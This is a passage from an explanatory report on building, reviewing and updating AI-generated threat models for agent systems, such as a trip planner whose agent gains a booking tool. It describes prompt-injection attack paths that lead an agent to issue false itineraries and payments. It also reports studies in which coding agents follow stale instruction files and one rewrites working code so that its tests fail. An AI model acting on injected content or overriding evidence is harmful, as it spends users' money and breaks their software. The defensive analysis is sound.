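| Entries | 200 | 193 | 190 |
| False entries | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 95.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Missing facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

A reviewer who only approves or rejects entries can remove them but not add new ones, so recall stays the same, or falls if the reviewer rejects a true fact by mistake. Even the perfect reviewer does not recover the 20 missing facts.

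An attack usually depends on several facts at once, so even a recall of 90.5% can leave many attacks incomplete. If the missing facts are spread at random, the chance that all four facts behind the theft of the bookings are present is about 0.905⁴, or 67%. For the false itinerary in the trip planner, which needed 12 facts, the chance is about 30%. In practice, missing facts probably cluster, since a model that overlooks one missing guardrail may overlook them all. Whole groups of attacks would then be missing, while others would still be complete.

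The reviewer also has no sign that anything is wrong. After reading 200 entries and correcting seven, most people would feel they had checked the threat model thoroughly.

### Estimating how much is missing

Comparing two separate extractions can help estimate how many facts are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

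Suppose one extraction finds 90 true facts, another finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second extraction found 72 of the first one's 90 facts, or 80%. If it is equally good at finding all the other facts, its 80 facts are 80% of the total, so there are about 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ facts on the two lists and m on both:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different facts, so about two are still missing.

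Before estimating the total, a person has to remove false facts, because an invented fact usually appears on only one list and raises the estimate. They also have to merge different names for the same agent, or the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

The calculation assumes that the two extractions find facts independently of each other. Two runs of the same model are far from independent, because they tend to find and miss the same facts. Suppose the system has 125 facts, and 25 of them are of a kind the model never extracts, such as what customers write in the notes box. The two runs find 90 and 80 of the other 100, with 72 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 100, which would mean that two facts are missing, when the true number is 27.

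Using a different company's model should help, though two models reading the same outdated document will still share its mistakes. Using different sources helps more but can make the estimate too high. Documents are good for finding out who approves refunds, while code is better for tracing where a payment key goes, so the two lists may overlap less than they would by chance. If 90 facts from documents and 80 from code had only 50 in common, the formula would give a total of 144. The best facts to compare are those that both sources should contain, such as the connections between components.

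A team can treat the estimate of missing facts from two runs of one model as a minimum. If the estimate is 15, the draft isn't ready for review. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the draft is complete, and telling reviewers that "both runs agree" may only make them less careful.

### Ways to organise the review

The easiest improvement is to put the evidence next to each fact. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more than they should, but reduce that overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer is therefore better off with the line of code, or the original sentence and its date, than with a model-written argument that the fact is true. The reviewer should also see any evidence against the fact. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool for investigating security alerts that shows analysts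 evidence for and against each explanation and makes no recommendation. For the claim "customer details stay in the bookings database", the reviewer would see the design document that supports it beside a trace of the agent mailing out a phone number.

Schneider and colleagues gave students a diagram with links to the code. On average, this didn't improve the evidence students gave for their answers. Students who said they used the links for most questions scored about four times as high on evidence as those who used them less. But students chose whether to use the links, so the better students may simply have used them more.

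Missing defences are harder to check, because there is no line of code to link to. When Schneider's students had to show that connections weren't encrypted, their average evidence score was below 0.3 out of 2, with or without the diagram. For a fact like "nothing filters incoming mail", the tool could list the files it searched and what it searched for, so the reviewer could judge whether the search was wide enough. At two minutes per fact, reviewing 200 facts takes nearly seven hours.

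To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a team can plant errors. If it adds 20 false facts to the list and the reviewer rejects 14, the reviewer's catch rate is about 70%. If the reviewer also rejected 7 of the model's own errors, the team can estimate that the model made about 10 and that about 3 are still in the threat model. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted facts the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The planted facts also have to resemble the model's own mistakes, such as listing a sensible defence that the system doesn't have, or they will be too easy to spot.

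Planting errors makes the list 10% longer, and some reviewers will resent the test. A program also has to remove every planted error afterwards, because any that remain would make the threat model wrong. Researchers test language models the same way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares model reviewers on 30 artefacts with five planted defects each, and some of those defects are missing functions. A team could also test whether its human reviewers notice omissions by deleting ten known facts from the draft and counting how many the reviewers put back.

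Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on the facts that matter most. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a responsible person decide, based on how critical or complex a change is, whether people should review it as well as a model. With facts and rules, a program can help make that decision by removing each listed defence in turn, rerunning the engine and counting the attacks that appear. A defence that blocks 30 attacks is worth testing on the real system before one that blocks none. It makes sense for the tool to set these priorities because developers may not. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that developers' trust in AI coding assistants was poorly matched to how security-sensitive the work was.

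At the repair shop, the reviewers might spend five minutes each on 40 important facts and two minutes each on a random 30 of the other 160. That takes a little over four hours instead of nearly seven, but the unchecked facts will contain some errors. Even if all 30 in the sample are true, there could plausibly be a dozen false facts among the 160. The ranking also relies on the existing rules and facts, so a fact may look unimportant only because another rule or fact is missing.

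None of this does much about omissions. The most promising way to catch them is to have reviewers draw the system before they see the draft. Tufano and colleagues similarly recommend showing developers an automatic code review only after they have submitted their own. Each drawing also gives the team a separate list of the system's parts, which they can compare with the model's list to estimate how many parts both missed. People tend to draw the obvious parts, which the model also finds, so this estimate will usually be too low as well.

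Drawing first takes perhaps half an hour per person, and people may resist doing work that a machine has already done. Drawing first can also make them too attached to their own version. *ContextBuddy* warns that delaying an AI's recommendations can lead people, particularly experienced analysts who distrust AI, to ignore good ones. Requiring reviewers to explain every difference between the drawing and the draft would partly prevent this. A drawing of a large system will be too rough to reveal many missing details, but it could still show that the model left out a whole component.

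A second language model can do some of the checking, but a person should make the final decision. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, model reviewers can judge code badly while giving plausible reasons. The second model may be best used to look for contradictions and gaps and raise them as questions for a person.

### What people lose when they only approve

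On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack argues that people may be unable to judge a generated threat model, because this takes some skill in threat modelling and a language model's output sounds confident even when it is wrong. Boredom with tedious output makes judging it harder. He also worries, without elaborating, about how people will develop their skills and understand their own software. Shostack advises IriusRisk, which sells AI tools for threat modelling, so he does not reject such tools.

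His concerns support the broader objection that much of the value of threat modelling comes from people thinking together. The Dutch practitioners who valued the process above the document held a similar view. At the repair shop, a developer knows that the agent treats a refund as approved if nobody answers within 24 hours. Dana knows that she doesn't read the shop's mail on Sundays. If they review a list separately, the developer will confirm that the agent asks for approval and Dana will confirm that she gives it. If they talk for ten minutes, one of them may realise that a large refund requested on Saturday night will go through without her approval. No document or code records Dana's day off, and a model's questions are unlikely to cover it.

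The reply is that most systems would otherwise get no threat model, so a generated one doesn't replace a conversation that would have taken place. This is plausible, since the Dutch security teams had a backlog and the Belgian consultants' projects took an average of 69 expert hours. Shostack himself concedes that a generated threat model may be better than none.

This reply is convincing for one of a company's many minor internal applications, but much less so for its payment system, where the company can spare the time for the meeting. It also depends on someone reading the draft and changing something because of it.

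A team could keep part of the conversation by meeting for an hour. They would draw the system together for the first 20 minutes, then discuss how the drawing differs from the model's draft. If an expert spent another two hours preparing and writing up the changes, each system would take three expert hours, so 69 hours would cover 23 systems instead of one. The reviews would be shallower, but Dana and the developer would still meet in person.

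## Updating the threat model when the system changes

Three expert hours per system is affordable once or twice a year, but a team that merges ten code changes a week can't hold a meeting for each one. It needs a procedure that works out which facts a change could affect and asks people only about those:

1. Detect the change, such as a pull request (a proposed code change) or a new version of the language model.
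2. Find the recorded facts whose provenance the change touches.
3. Extract facts again from whatever changed.
4. Compare the new facts with the old ones.
5. Send the differences to a reviewer who can check them.
6. Run the rules again to recompute the derived threats.
7. If nothing changed, record why.

Looking up provenance finds recorded facts that may have become false, but it can't find new facts, because no recorded fact cites a file that didn't exist before. The extraction therefore has to read the changed files in full. Facts about missing defences, such as "Nothing filters the traveller's request", need a separate check because they come from a search of all the code and a change to any file could make them false.

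Santra and colleagues count a helper function as part of every tool that uses it, because a capability added for one tool can reach the others. When a helper changes, an update to the threat model should therefore recheck every tool that uses it. It also helps to include a function name or a quotation in the provenance as well as a line number, because adding one line at the top of a file changes every line number below it.

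### A booking tool for the trip planner

Suppose the trip planner's developers let its itinerary agent book the hotels it recommends. Their pull request adds a file with a function, `bookTrip`, that sends a hotel's name, the dates and the price to a booking company and charges the traveller's saved card. It also changes one line in an existing file to add the function to the agent's tools.

The program looks up the facts that cite the existing file. They record that the itinerary agent uses GPT-4o-mini, takes its input from the research agent and gives the user the final answer, all of which is still true. The program also checks whether the pull request has added a filter for the traveller's request, which it hasn't. It then reads both files and proposes five new facts:

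| New fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `execCode(itinerary, bookTrip)` | The agent has the booking tool |
| `outputAgent(itinerary, action)` | The agent now acts for the user as well as answering in text |
| `externalInteraction(itinerary, internet)` | The agent sends requests to the booking company |
| `externalInteraction(internet, itinerary)` | The agent receives the booking company's replies |
| `canPay(bookTrip)` | The tool can spend the traveller's money |

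The first four use predicates that Gandhi and colleagues defined for ATAG. In MulVAL, `execCode` means an attacker can run code on a machine, but ATAG uses it to list an agent's tools. ATAG has no predicate for spending money, so someone has to add `canPay`.

The developer who wrote the tool can confirm the first four facts from the code. Whoever manages the account with the booking company has to confirm the last one, because the company might ask travellers to approve each charge. This example assumes it doesn't.

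The engine now runs the three old rules on the new facts and derives the same three threats as before. The rule for excessive agency doesn't apply to the itinerary agent, even though that agent can contact the internet, because the rule also requires the agent before it, the research agent, to be open to prompt injection. Under ATAG's rules, only an agent that reads the user's request can be open to it, and the research agent doesn't read the request. The list of threats therefore stays the same, although an attacker who could send a tourist to the wrong place can now make the tourist pay for a hotel there.

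The threat model needs a new rule:

```
falsePayment(C) :-
    excessiveAgency(B), hacl(B, C),
    execCode(C, T), canPay(T),
    llmEngine(C, M), vulExists(M, badContent),
    not hasGuardrail(C, paymentApproval).
```

An attacker who can mislead agent B can cause a false payment if B passes its output to agent C, C has a payment tool, C's model accepts crafted content and nobody has recorded an approval step. With this rule, the engine adds `falsePayment(itinerary)` as a fourth threat. If the developers later make the traveller confirm each booking, they can record this as an approval step, and the engine no longer lists the threat.

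After each update, the program can list any new facts that no rule uses, which would have exposed the missing rule. None of the rules that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for their two 2025 applications has `execCode` as a condition, so recording a new tool can never add a threat by itself. A reviewer who sees "the agent has a booking tool" on the list of unused facts has good reason to ask what an attacker could do with the tool.

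The old threats also need review. Someone may have rated the false itinerary "medium" when the worst result was a wasted journey. None of the 12 facts behind that threat have changed, so a program that flags a threat for re-rating only when its facts change won't flag this one. It should also flag a threat when any agent on the attack path gains a tool.

### Checking what an update removes

An update can delete a real threat by mistake, and the shorter list of threats then looks like progress. One safeguard is to keep a list of attacks known to work and check that the updated threat model still contains them. If an update that was only supposed to add a booking tool also removes the false itinerary attack, the program should block the update until someone explains the removal.

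Apache Magpie (2026), a set of AI agent skills that open-source maintainers use to handle security reports and releases, has a similar check. The project uses its threat model to help decide which vulnerability reports to accept and which to close. It tests every proposed change to the threat model on past reports that led to a fix, and rejects any change that would have closed one of them. When the maintainers tried a draft on about 40 old items, three of its claims would have closed reports of flaws that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those claims.

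This also protects against people who want the threat model to be wrong. Apache Magpie lists among its threats that someone whose report was rejected writes "the team agreed this is by design" in a comment, hoping the updating program will copy it into the threat model.

### Recording that nothing changed

Most changes don't affect the threat model. Even if the next pull request only corrects the spelling of "Palermo", the program should record the date, the pull request, the facts it checked and why it left them unchanged. Otherwise someone who opens the threat model in six months can't tell whether the booking tool had no effect on it or nobody checked.

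*Your Threat Model Was Stale the Day You Saved It* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) makes this argument for a product from Pixee, a security company Dabirsiaghi co-founded. When code reaches a repository's main branch, an AI agent decides whether the threat model needs a revision. Either way, it records its reason and the pull request that prompted the check. Pixee was still rolling this feature out in November 2026, and Dabirsiaghi gives no figures on how often the agent decides correctly.

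A wrong "no revision needed" result is easy to miss because the procedure ends there and a reviewer has nothing to read. A team could have a person check ten of these results a month, chosen at random. It could also put every change to an agent's tools, permissions or standing instructions through the whole procedure, regardless of the language model's result.

### What should start an update

*Continuous TRAIL*, written by the security consultancy Trail of Bits for clients who have just received a threat model, recommends that teams fit updates into the way they already work. If developers design and build a feature in one large pull request, they should update the threat model before merging. If the team reviews designs first, it should update the threat model at the review and again before considering the change finished. A team that plans work in tickets can create tickets for updating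 the threat model, and any team can put one person in charge of updates.

Trail of Bits decides whether a change matters by asking whether it adds a component, a trust zone, a threat actor (such as a new user role) or a connection between trust zones. A trust zone is a group of components where an attacker who gets into one effectively gets into the others. The booking tool matters by this test because it is a new component and connects to an outside company.

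All four questions are about additions, so if a developer deletes the step in which travellers approve a payment, the answer to each is no. Trail of Bits tells teams to keep their security assumptions up to date, which might catch the deletion, but it would be safer to ask directly whether a change removes or weakens a defence. It would also help to ask whether a change rewords an agent's instructions.

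| Trigger | What it catches at the trip planner | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The plan to let an agent spend money, before anyone writes code | Anything the developers build differently, and changes too small for a review |
| Code change | The booking tool, before it goes live | Changes outside the repository |
| Schedule | A new model version or a changed payment setting | Anything that happens between two reviews, until the next one |
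| Incident | A wrong assumption that nobody thought to check | Weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet |

With a quarterly schedule, a change waits six or seven weeks on average before anyone considers it. That is too slow for a booking tool, but a schedule may be the only thing that prompts a review of changes that produce no event. After an incident, the team should correct the fact that was wrong and then recheck other facts from the same source. For example, if a false booking shows that the company's sales page was wrong about payment approval, the team should doubt everything else it took from that page.

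These triggers work best together. Apache Magpie revises its threat model when it ships a new kind of tool, changes what runs outside the agent's sandbox or edits the agent's settings, and when a vulnerability report doesn't fit any of the model's categories. It also lists a quarterly exercise in which people attack the system, but describes it as "not yet scheduled". Such an exercise is easier to put off than the review of a new tool, which arrives as a pull request that somebody has to approve.

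### Changes that no repository shows

Suppose the trip planner's code stays exactly the same for a month. Any of these changes could still make its threat model wrong:

| Change | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud setting | Someone raises the booking account's spending limit from €500 to €5,000 | Export the settings every day and compare them |
| Language model | The supplier points the same model name at a newer version | Log the version that each reply reports, and rerun the attack tests when it changes |
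| Remote tool | The booking company adds a function that cancels trips | Save the list of functions and their descriptions, and compare it at each connection |
| Permissions | A payment key gains the right to issue refunds | List what each key and account may do |

A program can make most of these comparisons without a language model. The comparisons produce the same kind of event as a pull request, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

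Remote tools are the hardest case. If the owner changes the code but not the description, comparing descriptions won't reveal the change. ACaM can't help because it has no access to code on someone else's server. The team can pin the version of a tool it installs itself, but often not of one that another company runs. Apache Magpie's threat model lists two MCP servers that Magpie uses in whatever version is newest. Facts about such tools should have an expiry date, after which they count as unconfirmed until someone runs a few test calls.

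Changes on one person's computer are also easy to miss. Apache Magpie describes a maintainer who lets the agent read a folder of passwords while investigating a login problem and forgets to revoke that access. The project automatically checks the settings in its repository, but that check can't detect local edits. The agent could report its actual settings at the start of every run, which would at least put them in a log.

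### Does Codex Security revise its own threat model?

OpenAI's Codex Security, still a research preview in autumn 2026, looks for vulnerabilities in GitHub repositories. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the product uses a language model to summarise the code's architecture and entry points, runs further extractors, and merges the results into a threat model, which is a short prose overview that the team can read and edit. It then scans the repository's history and new commits (saved changes to the code), using the threat model to decide what to look for and which findings matter most.

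It is less clear whether the product revises the threat model after the first draft. The FAQ says the product creates the initial version, which users can update as the architecture changes. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* adds that the product works to "build and refresh scan context as new commits come in". The threat model is part of that context, so this could mean that the product revises it too. But the same page tells users to update the threat model themselves and revisit it later. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, some users copy the text into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discuss it there and paste the improved version back.

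When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, it said the product can itself refine the threat model using feedback from a user who changes the severity of a finding. None of these documents describe it rewriting the threat model because a commit changed the architecture. If the trip planner's developers used it, a scan might well find a flaw in the booking tool, but they shouldn't assume that the threat model had been updated to include payments.

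OpenAI also offers a plugin that scans code from inside Codex, and the plugin's instructions are public. In version 1.0.0, *Security Threat Model* told the language model to stop if a threat model already existed, so the first draft stayed unchanged until someone replaced it. A later version, which Tessl's *threat-model* reproduces, reuses a saved threat model only if it belongs to the same repository and the same version of the code, and otherwise generates a new one. The plugin leaves a user-supplied threat model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision.

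The later instructions let the plugin update an old draft, but they make corrections harder to keep. Users can protect their edits by supplying the edited threat model, but the plugin then stops updating the rest of it.

Other companies promise more automatic updates. ThreatModeler claims that its NexusAI identifies changes in a system's architecture and proposes updates for people to review (Help Net Security, *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates*). Apiiro claims that its product continuously compares threat models with the implementation and reports where they differ (Help Net Security, *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists*). Neither announcement gives figures on how many changes the product catches or how many of its proposals are wrong.

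### Partial updates and full rebuilds

A partial update extracts only the facts that a change could affect, while a full rebuild extracts everything again. Cost is not much of an obstacle to rebuilding, since 50 rebuilds a month would cost less than $40 at ACaM's $0.77 per agent.

The main drawback is that a rebuild also produces differences when nothing has changed. With the 0.5% to 2% of values that Santra and colleagues found varying between runs of ACaM, an agent with six tools and 19 properties per tool would have:

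6 × 19 × 0.005 ≈ 0.6 spurious changes per rebuild

6 × 19 × 0.02 ≈ 2.3 spurious changes per rebuild

A reviewer should expect roughly one or two, probably closer to one, since only a few agents reached the upper end of the range. The number is somewhat higher if the agent's control loop and helper functions count, because ACaM fills in properties for those too.

A team that rebuilds after each of 50 merges a month would get about 30 to 115 spurious changes. Checking them at two minutes each would take one to four hours, which is tolerable. But if five of the merges change the system, and each changes five facts, there are only 25 real changes, so between half and four fifths of what the reviewer reads would be spurious. People who keep approving meaningless changes may stop reading them carefully.

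ACaM is also unusually stable, because static analysis determines most of its values. A pipeline like Gehrig's, which relies on a language model for all the content, would give reviewers far more spurious changes if it rebuilt the threat model after every merge.

Partial updates avoid most spurious changes. If an edit affects only one of the six tools, only 19 values can change spuriously, which works out to about one spurious change every three to ten updates. But partial updates can miss effects on code that nobody edited. In ACaM's news example, `sync_prefs` sends everything in shared memory to an outside service. Suppose it did this harmlessly for a year, until a developer changed `get_news` to store its token in shared memory. `sync_prefs` now leaks the token, but an update limited to changed files would extract new facts about `get_news` and keep the old fact that `sync_prefs` leaks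 nothing.

The two approaches can be combined. Static analysis is quick and always gives the same result for the same code, so a program can run it on everything after each change. The program can save each of the language model's answers with the exact input that produced it, and query the model again only if that input changes. In the news example, static analysis would find that shared memory now contains a secret. That changes the input for `sync_prefs`, so the language model would assess that tool again. The answers for unaffected tools would stay the same, so the reviewer would see no spurious changes.

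Santra and colleagues don't describe such a scheme, and part of ACaM would need adjusting to support it. ACaM sets its rules for recognising network calls only once per codebase, so the rules may miss calls made through a payment library that the trip planner's developers add later. A change that adds a library should therefore trigger a new review of the rules.

Saved answers also preserve mistakes. If the language model wrongly classified a tool as harmless in March, that answer remains until somebody edits the code. Occasionally rebuilding the full threat model, perhaps once a month or when a better language model comes out, may correct the mistake. Running the rebuild twice on the same code shows which values vary between runs, so the reviewer can treat them as uncertain instead of attributing the differences to changes in the system.

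### Keeping people's corrections

If a rebuild simply replaces the old threat model, it deletes every correction that people have made. The best protection is to store corrections separately from the generated facts. Each correction needs the fact it applies to, the generated value it replaced, the person's name, the date and the evidence. After each extraction, the program compares the old generated value, the correction and the new generated value, much as programmers' tools merge two people's edits to the same file:

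| Old generated value | Person's correction | New generated value | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | Travellers approve payments | No approval step | Keeps the correction |
| No approval step | Travellers approve payments | Travellers approve payments | Keeps the fact, with both sources |
| Spending limit of €500 | Spending limit of €300 | Spending limit of €1,000 | Asks the person |

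In the first row, the language model has probably repeated its mistake, because the approval step is in the booking company's settings and the code doesn't show it. In the last row, something has changed since the person made the correction, and the program can't reliably tell which limit is right.

The program must also keep a list of the false entries that reviewers remove, or the next rebuild may well add them again. Each rejection should expire when the relevant code or document changes.

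Apache Magpie labels every claim in its threat model with the claim's origin: a project document, a maintainer's confirmation (with the month), a cautious assumption, or an inference from the code. An inference can never justify closing a vulnerability report. A program that updates a threat model could use similar labels to decide what it may overwrite, replacing its own inferences but asking before it changes anything a person has confirmed.

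Changes to generated facts and to corrections can go through the same review. For example, the AI agent in GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* can create or improve a threat model, and opens a draft merge request for the security team. Reviewers can see and comment on each changed line, as they would with code.

A correction can go out of date, which matters most when it adds a defence. If someone recorded in May that travellers approve payments, the program could ask that person to confirm in November that they still do. If nobody answers, the program should treat the approval step as missing and put the false payment back on the list of threats.

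## Whether maintained threat models stay accurate

A team can update its threat model after every merge and still end up with an inaccurate one if the updates miss changes or make correct entries wrong. No published study has followed a maintained threat model for months and counted how many of its facts stayed true. The accuracy figures for ThreMoLIA, ACaM and similar tools all come from fixed versions of a system.

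In the conference talk *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, Ravindra describes a way to derive threat models from code and configuration and compare successive versions. Ravindra promises real-world examples in the abstract but gives no error rates there.

Practitioners' accounts don't settle the question either. The seven developers in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* rated three methods after reading a report on them, without using any of them. They wanted threat modelling connected to their ticket system, with a clear owner, which might well help to keep it current. The study warns that these are first impressions and not evidence of long-term use. Eight of the eleven experts Jamil and colleagues interviewed had some way of revising threat models continuously, but some followed it only as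 a formality, to get a system to its next stage. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer report on the Dutch interviews, adds that penetration tests often turn up issues that teams had left unresolved. A company could start by counting how many recorded defences each test disproves.

### How instruction files age

The closest evidence comes from instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project for coding agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 of these files with the code and its history. It checked path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which forbid one part of the program from using another.

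About 98% of the path claims were right in the latest version. Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 claims that were right when written, for a median of 1.7 months each, and found that about 1 in 100 went stale per month. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the file. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, a median of 59 days after the path had disappeared.

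Dependency rules were much worse. Of 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, since the checking program had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules it had passed. In most cases the code that broke the rule was older than the file, and the developers had described the system they wanted rather than the one they had. For example, one project told agents not to import a library it was "actively removing", while 132 imports of that library remained.

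A defence stated in a threat model is more like a dependency rule than a path claim, because it may describe only what the developers intended. Whether a folder exists is also about the easiest fact to check, so a team should probably expect less than 98% for facts about permissions or refund limits.

### Missed changes and damaged entries

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, used 25,511 pull requests from 714 repositories to test whether language models can detect when a code change makes a project's README (its introductory page) out of date. The best set-up, which used the open model Qwen-3-32B, flagged half of the pull requests in which developers had updated the README and 1.3% of the others.

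Only about 1 pull request in 100 comes with a README update. Out of 1,000 pull requests, the program would therefore catch 5 of the 10 that do and raise about 13 false alarms, so 28% of its flags would be correct. Gao and colleagues conclude that it isn't reliable enough to keep a README current. False alarms might be less of a problem for a threat model. If 5 merges in 50 change the system, about 80% of the same program's flags would be correct, but it would still miss half of the changes.

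These models were fairly small, and a leading model would probably do better. But Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, found that a small model given code changes in a structured form beat fine-tuned language models by 4% to 11% in F1 at spotting outdated code comments. *DocSync* (2026) describes a system that drafts documentation updates and then checks each draft against the code, which should catch some mistakes before they reach the document. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* covers tasks such as recovering diagrams from code and evaluating them, which a researcher can test on a single version of a program.

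An update can also damage entries that were right. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and recipes. Each task had a reverse, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back into one. After 20 edits, the documents from the three best models had lost an average of 25% of their content, or between 1% and 2% per edit.

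The result is a good reason not to let a language model rewrite a whole threat model, although the tasks were harder than changing one line and the newest models tested date from early 2026. Giving the models basic tools for editing files didn't help. The type of document did matter, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss. It seems safest to have the language model propose changes to individual facts and have an ordinary script apply them, so that facts the proposal doesn't mention stay unchanged.

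### A simple model of error over time

Missed changes and damaged entries add up over the months, and a short formula shows how fast. Let p be the share of recorded facts that are wrong. Each month, a share c of the facts changes in the real system, and updates catch a share d of those changes. Updates also wrongly alter a share f of the true facts, and audits (checks of existing entries, whether or not anything has changed) repair a share r of the errors. Then:

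p(next) = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(c(1 − d) + f)

The first term represents the errors that remain after the audit. The second represents statements that were correct but became wrong, either because the system changed and nobody noticed or because an update to the threat model introduced the error.

Suppose c is 3%, d is 90% and f is 0.2%, with no audits. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a threat model. Each month, 3% × 10% + 0.2% = 0.5% of the correct facts become wrong. In a threat model with 200 facts, all correct at the start, that is about one new error a month. After a year, 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%, of the facts are wrong.

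| | Wrong after one year | Wrong after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 31% | 67% |
| Updates with the values above | 6% | 17% |
| The same, but catching only half of the changes | 19% | 46% |
| The same, but altering 1% of true facts a month | 15% | 38% |
| The values above, plus audits that repair 10% of errors a month | 3.5% | 5% |

Without audits, the error keeps growing however good the updates are. Monthly audits that fix 10% of the errors make it level off at 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.1), or about 5%, where repairs balance new errors. Reviewers can find about 10% of the errors by rechecking 20 of the 200 facts each month, chosen at random, if they never miss an error in the facts they check. At two minutes per fact, this takes 40 minutes. If they catch only 70% of the errors they look at, they need to check about 29 facts to find the same share.

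A program can do part of this work. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a language model that writes a wiki and repairs it periodically, after a set number of articles. The model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages, and adds recurring errors to a list that guides later writing. But a model that checks its own wiki may miss mistakes it would make again.

The formula is sensitive to f because f applies to every true fact, while c(1 − d) covers only the few changes the model misses. Updating is no better than doing nothing once f reaches c × d, which is 2.7% here. A model that rewrote the threat model every week and damaged 1.5% of the facts each time would be well past that point.

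For path claims, Ghimire and Damian's figures suggest that c is about 1% and that developers fixed roughly 56% of stale claims within a month. With those values, and if updates did no damage, about 5% of the claims would be wrong after a year. This is close to the 6% above because the slower change would offset the poorer upkeep.

Wrong facts compound along an attack path, just as missing ones do. If 5% of the facts are wrong, independently of each other, a path that depends on seven facts has a 0.95⁷, or about 70%, chance of being entirely correct. After a year without updates, that chance would be 8%.

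### Where the formula goes wrong

The examples assume a threat model that starts with no errors, which no real one does. If 18% of the facts were wrong on the first day, as with the dependency rules, 23% would be wrong after a year of updates without audits. Auditing 10% of the facts each month would reduce that to about 8%.

The formula also leaves out missing facts. The trip planner's booking tool added five facts to the system, and a threat model that lacked all five would have the same p as before. Someone who tracks only p could see it stay low while the list of threats became less and less complete.

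Errors aren't independent either. If all seven facts on a path come from one sales page and are either all true or all false, the path is right 95% of the time rather than 70%. Average accuracy is higher, but a single bad source can make every path that relies on it wrong.

Facts also don't change at a steady rate. In Ghimire and Damian's data, half of the claims that went stale did so within about 20 days of being written, perhaps because developers were still reorganising the code. The study followed most files for only two or three months, so it would have missed many slower changes, but a burst of early errors is plausible for a new system. A new threat model might therefore be worth auditing after two weeks rather than at the end of the first quarter.

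Audits repair some kinds of error better than others. If half of the facts concerned settings at outside companies, which the auditors can't see, errors in that half would build up as if there were no audits. About 11% of all the facts would then be wrong after three years, instead of 5%.

Finally, the formula counts every error the same, although one wrong entry about a defence could do more harm than fifty wrong entries about file names. Gao and colleagues describe a single harmful error in the README of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. The README told users to update the program with a command that no longer fetched the latest fix. Over three and a half months, 518 of the project's 670 new problem reports were about a fault that the developers had already fixed.

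### When the old entry beats new evidence

Some errors persist through many updates because the language model follows the existing text. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed.

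Xu and Wu blame the way the agents receive the two sources. The software passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction but passes the code as tool output, which models learn to give lower priority as a protection against prompt injection. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the code and report every disagreement, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

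A program that updates a threat model could use a similar sentence and pass the old threat model to the language model as data rather than as instructions. But in the experiment the file was always the outdated source. If the threat model includes a step where travellers approve payments and the code no longer does, a developer may have deleted the step by mistake. The program should record that the step is gone and also alert someone.

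The model can also rely on something it read earlier in the same session, even after the source has changed. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the configuration file, but the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. Starting each update in a new session and rereading the sources avoids this.

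A new session may also help the model catch its own mistakes. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often miss errors in their own output that they correct in text from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and proposes having the model review its work in a separate session. Earlier mistakes can also lead to new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models did better at a long task when they saw less of their own faulty history, and that asking them to check themselves didn't fully solve the problem. Newer models may be less affected, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer.

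But a new session doesn't help if the program gives the model its old answer along with the evidence. It would be safer to have the model extract each fact without seeing the recorded value, then compare the two values with a script. Nobody seems to have tested this on threat models. This method would produce more spurious changes, so a team might use it only for audits.

### Reviewers who approve more and more

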